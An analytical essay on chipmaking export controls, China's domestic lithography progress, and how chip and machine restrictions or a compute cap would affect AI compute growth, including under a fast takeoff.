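The United States, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the machines used to make chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, and American engineers have needed one to support production there. Japan has required licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Dutch rules, which apply to ASML, have covered deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines such as immersion scanners since September 2023.

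In 2024, the Dutch government added more DUV machines to its export control list. It stresses that officials decide case by case and that the measure is not an export ban (*The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) identifies the added machines as two older immersion models. Sterling reported for Reuters a few days later that ASML also needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for controlled machines it has already sold.

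Export controls have completely blocked sales of EUV machines to China. ASML has never sold one to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales in 2018.

Congress may soon go further with the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt American rules on chipmaking machines. Supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before the end-of-year recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). It would cover immersion scanners and support for those already in China (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits*). The Dutch trade minister called the restrictions "far, far too far" and warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to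 curb ASML sales to China*). JP Morgan estimates that the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%.

Chip rules have changed much faster than anyone can build a fab. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS never enforced it and withdrew it in November 2026. A September 2025 rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies has been on hold since November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the pause until January 10, 2027. A control on machines takes years to show its full effect, so it works only if several governments in a row keep it. The refusal to sell EUV machines has lasted that long, but few other rules have yet been tested this way.

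### How soon does a control take effect?

A ban on chip sales immediately affects new deliveries but not installed chips. The loss grows every year because the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year. After one year without new chips, a country that had kept pace with the world would have 38% of the compute it would otherwise have had, falling to 15% after two years and 6% after three. It can replace some of the loss within months by renting or smuggling chips, which is why BIS now targets both. Making chips domestically requires fabs, which in China have taken an average of 23 months from the start of construction to the start of production.

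A control on machines takes longer to affect the supply of chips. After a scanner arrives, a new fab typically needs about a year to start production, and testing, packaging and installing the first chips takes about ten more weeks. Blocking a scanner's delivery today therefore starts to reduce the buyer's supply of chips about 14 months from now. If the rule stops only new orders, the delay is more than two years, because ASML delivers EUV machines more than a year after the order.

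Cutting off spare parts and repairs reduces the output of machines that are already running. If a fab's scanners are available 60% of the time instead of 90%, it loses a third of its exposures, the same as if it had lost a third of its scanners. How soon that would happen in China depends on how many spare parts its fabs have stored, which they don't publish.

Monitoring provides the warning that makes the other measures usable, though it doesn't itself take compute away from anyone. The building site of a large fab is too big to hide, so anyone with satellite images would usually see a new Chinese fab almost two years before it produced its first chips. They would learn much less about what happens inside. Chinese engineers finished an EUV prototype in early 2025 in a Shenzhen laboratory where recruits worked under false names, and the press first reported it that December.

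Small data centres are also easy to miss. The 760 H200s at the BIS threshold use about half a megawatt at 700 watts each, or perhaps one megawatt with servers and cooling. A data centre that size fits into an ordinary commercial building, so officials have to rely on the records of chip sellers and cloud companies to find it.

An agreed cap is the only measure that could limit the use of all installed chips from the first day, but software progress would weaken it. If chips account for a factor of 2.6 in the tenfold yearly growth of effective compute, software accounts for about 3.8. A fixed cap on the compute for one training run would therefore allow a run with 3.8 times as much effective compute each year. To hold the effective size of training runs constant, the parties would have to lower the cap by 74% every year. Through software alone, a developer with a hundredth of today's largest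 training budget could match today's largest run after about 3.4 years.

### Can China build its own lithography machines?

China's lithography programme is the best test of how long a control on machines can last, because China has money, engineers, a large market and a strong reason to replace what it can't buy. China is furthest along with immersion scanners. Potkin reported for Reuters in July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing them. The Information, which broke the story, reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's source expects the machines to need more testing.

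The evidence is thin. Tom's Hardware notes that a single unnamed source identified the manufacturer. It reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been testing a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025. Five machines a year compares with about 130 from ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), and the first ones will be used to test performance on real production lines. JP Morgan's analysts made the same point to clients, adding that mass production depends on yield, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers.

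Intel took 27 months to go from installing its first High-NA machine to selling products, which gives a rough idea of how long such checks take. At that pace, SMIC's tests would lead to products around the end of 2027. SMIC could take longer because ASML had already tested Intel's machine thoroughly, while the Chinese maker of SMIC's machine is new to the technology. It could also be faster because immersion lithography is two decades old.

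If the plan holds, China will have made about 25 immersion scanners by then. If each processes 100 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, which is generous for a first product, it will make about 613,000 exposures a year. A 7-nanometre wafer made without EUV needs perhaps 35 immersion exposures, so 25 machines could support about 440,000 wafers a year. TSMC ships almost as many 3-nanometre wafers in a single quarter, and those hold far more circuitry. Still, 440,000 wafers would be enough for a sizeable supply of AI chips, on top of those made with the ASML scanners already in China.

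If Congress passed the MATCH Act in December 2026, allies would have to follow by about the end of May 2027. China's first domestic replacements could be in production less than a year later, though in small numbers. Blocking new immersion scanners would therefore limit how much China can expand, while blocking parts and repairs could hurt its output sooner.

Chipmakers elsewhere would also benefit, because they could buy some of the ASML immersion scanners that China was no longer allowed to buy. These scanners were scarce in early 2026.

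EUV is much harder. Reuters reports that the Shenzhen prototype generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. Former ASML engineers built it partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. China can't equip dozens of fabs with salvaged and restricted parts. The main obstacle is the optics, the same mirrors that limit ASML. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

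*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) reports that a second Chinese project, by the start-up Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026. The company says that 90% of the components are domestic and that commercial use is three to five years away. ASML's sources reach about 500 watts. A wafer exposure that takes 30 seconds at 500 watts would take almost 17 minutes at 15 watts, so the machine would finish three or four wafers an hour.

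*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their controls. Ahn says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but Ahn has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. That is a good reason to be careful with this year's DUV reports too.

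The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because 2028 and 2030 are dates for a first working chip, while the sceptics are talking about a machine that a fab would want to buy. If a Chinese machine made its first chips in 2030 and then needed the same five to seven years as ASML's, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037, about a decade from now. China might go faster because it already knows that the design works, which ASML did not know when it built its first prototype in 2001.

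Automated research could shorten the first stage. Nobody outside the project knows how the four years until 2030 are divided, but suppose they consist of two years of thinking, one of tests and one of making parts. If thinking became ten times as fast and better choices cut the tests by a factor of 2.3, as in the TasteVal benchmark, the four years would shrink to about 1.6, and the first chips would come in mid-2028, close to the government's target. The later stage would speed up less, because it involves far more mirror polishing and test wafers.

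Controls on chips would do little to stop China from using AI for this work. At 500,000 tokens each per working day, 10,000 automated engineers need five billion tokens a day, or 0.05% of what OpenAI can generate. China already has enough chips for that. Controls could still delay the training of models good enough for the job.

ASML argues that a blockade is counterproductive because it would speed up China's own technology, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, so it would oppose the bill anyway. The argument has some support, since China began its drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, soon after the US began pressing the Dutch. But people inside the project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China for years and had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Controls can increase a country's effort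 and still leave it behind for a long time. So far the delay has clearly outweighed the extra effort, because without controls China could have bought EUV machines.

| Lever | When it starts to reduce compute | How long replacement takes | What automated research changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | At once for new chips; installed chips keep working | Months by renting or smuggling, years by building fabs | Speeds up chip design, with little effect on construction |
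| Limits on machine sales | About 14 months after a missed delivery | Perhaps 2028 for small numbers of immersion scanners, mid-2030s for EUV | Speeds up design and control software, with little effect on mirror polishing |
| Limits on parts and repairs | When stored parts run out | Unknown; second-hand parts help for a while | Helps engineers diagnose faults and copy parts |
| Monitoring | Only through the other levers | Does not apply | Helps analysts search images and sales records |
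| Agreed cap | At once, including installed chips | Software makes up a factor of about 3.8 a year | Makes the cap lose its effect sooner |

### What would change if deliveries stopped today?

The strongest objection to controls on chips is that AI companies already own so many of them. Effective compute grows tenfold a year because chips multiply it by 2.6 and software by 3.8. On a log scale, chips account for 41% of that growth (log 2.6 / log 10) and software for the other 59%. If all deliveries of AI chips stopped today, the growth from chips would stop, but the growth from software would continue at first.

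Software progress would probably slow down later. Once research effort stopped growing, each doubling of software efficiency would take about twice as long as the one before, based on the averages in the previous section. Efficiency now doubles roughly every six months, so the next doubling would take about six months and the one after that about twelve. Companies could reduce the slowdown for a while by moving chips from serving customers to research.

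The table shows effective compute as a multiple of today's. The second row is a milder case in which nobody can expand chip production, but existing fabs keep shipping as much computing power as they do now. This case roughly corresponds to a worldwide stop to new chipmaking machines.

| Scenario | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 10 | 100 |
| Deliveries continue at today's rate without growing | 7.5 | 43 |
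| Deliveries stop, software keeps its pace | 3.8 | 15 |
| Deliveries stop, software slows down | 2.8 | 4.7 |

A complete stop would leave the world with 5 to 15% of the effective compute it would otherwise have after two years. That is a large effect, but even in the last row effective compute almost triples within a year. The second row overstates the effect of stopping new machines, because fabs could keep raising their yields and customers could order better chip designs for existing machines. Machines delivered before the stop would also begin production during the first year. A ban on new machines would therefore reduce the world's effective compute by less than a quarter after one year, and by up to about half after two, compared with what it would otherwise be.

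### Would controls still matter in a fast takeoff?

The answer depends on whether the takeoff needs new chips. In the software-only calculation by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, while the world's stock of chips would double almost twice at its current pace. Stopping all deliveries at the start would remove about two of the eleven combined doublings, or 18% of the growth, less than half of today's 41%. The missing chips would matter more if a shortage of experiments limited software progress.

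Controls on chipmaking machines would take effect too late. If governments stopped all deliveries of scanners on the first day of a 17-month takeoff, the supply of chips would not be affected until about the fourteenth month. The only new measures that could work in time are an agreed cap on the use of installed chips and, less effectively, a halt to chip sales.

Controls imposed before a software-only takeoff could still decide who leads it. A country that had received no chips for two years would enter the takeoff with about 15% of the compute it would otherwise have had. It would need 2.7 extra doublings of software efficiency to match its rivals' starting point, and by the schedule of Chan and colleagues, the first 2.7 doublings take about ten months. Unless the country copied its rivals' software, the real gap would probably be larger, because having fewer chips would also limit its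 experiments. This is a good argument for using controls to keep a lead, but not for using them to slow the leader, whose chips are already installed.

Slow factories make controls much stronger if a takeoff stalls until better or more chips arrive. If only new fabs can end the stall, a government that can block scanners, mirrors or HBM can prolong it, and has time to decide whether to. New fabs now take 31 to 50 months from the start of planning, and the building site is visible for most of that time. New chip designs for existing fabs give much less warning, because they reach data centres about six months after the layout is finished and the fab looks the same from outside. A government that wanted to stop them would have to act through the foundries. The November 2026 rule on remote access already moves in this direction by making it harder for foundries and packaging companies to export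 advanced chips for designers that BIS has not approved.

Robots and AI could cut the warning time for an American fab to about 11 months at best. Governments can change export rules well within that time. The Dutch government's 2024 expansion of its export rules took effect one day after its announcement, and the American rule on remote access took effect on the day of publication. But both governments acted alone and only on exports. A cap that covered installed chips would need inspectors in data centres and an agreement among rivals, which could easily take longer than 11 months to negotiate.
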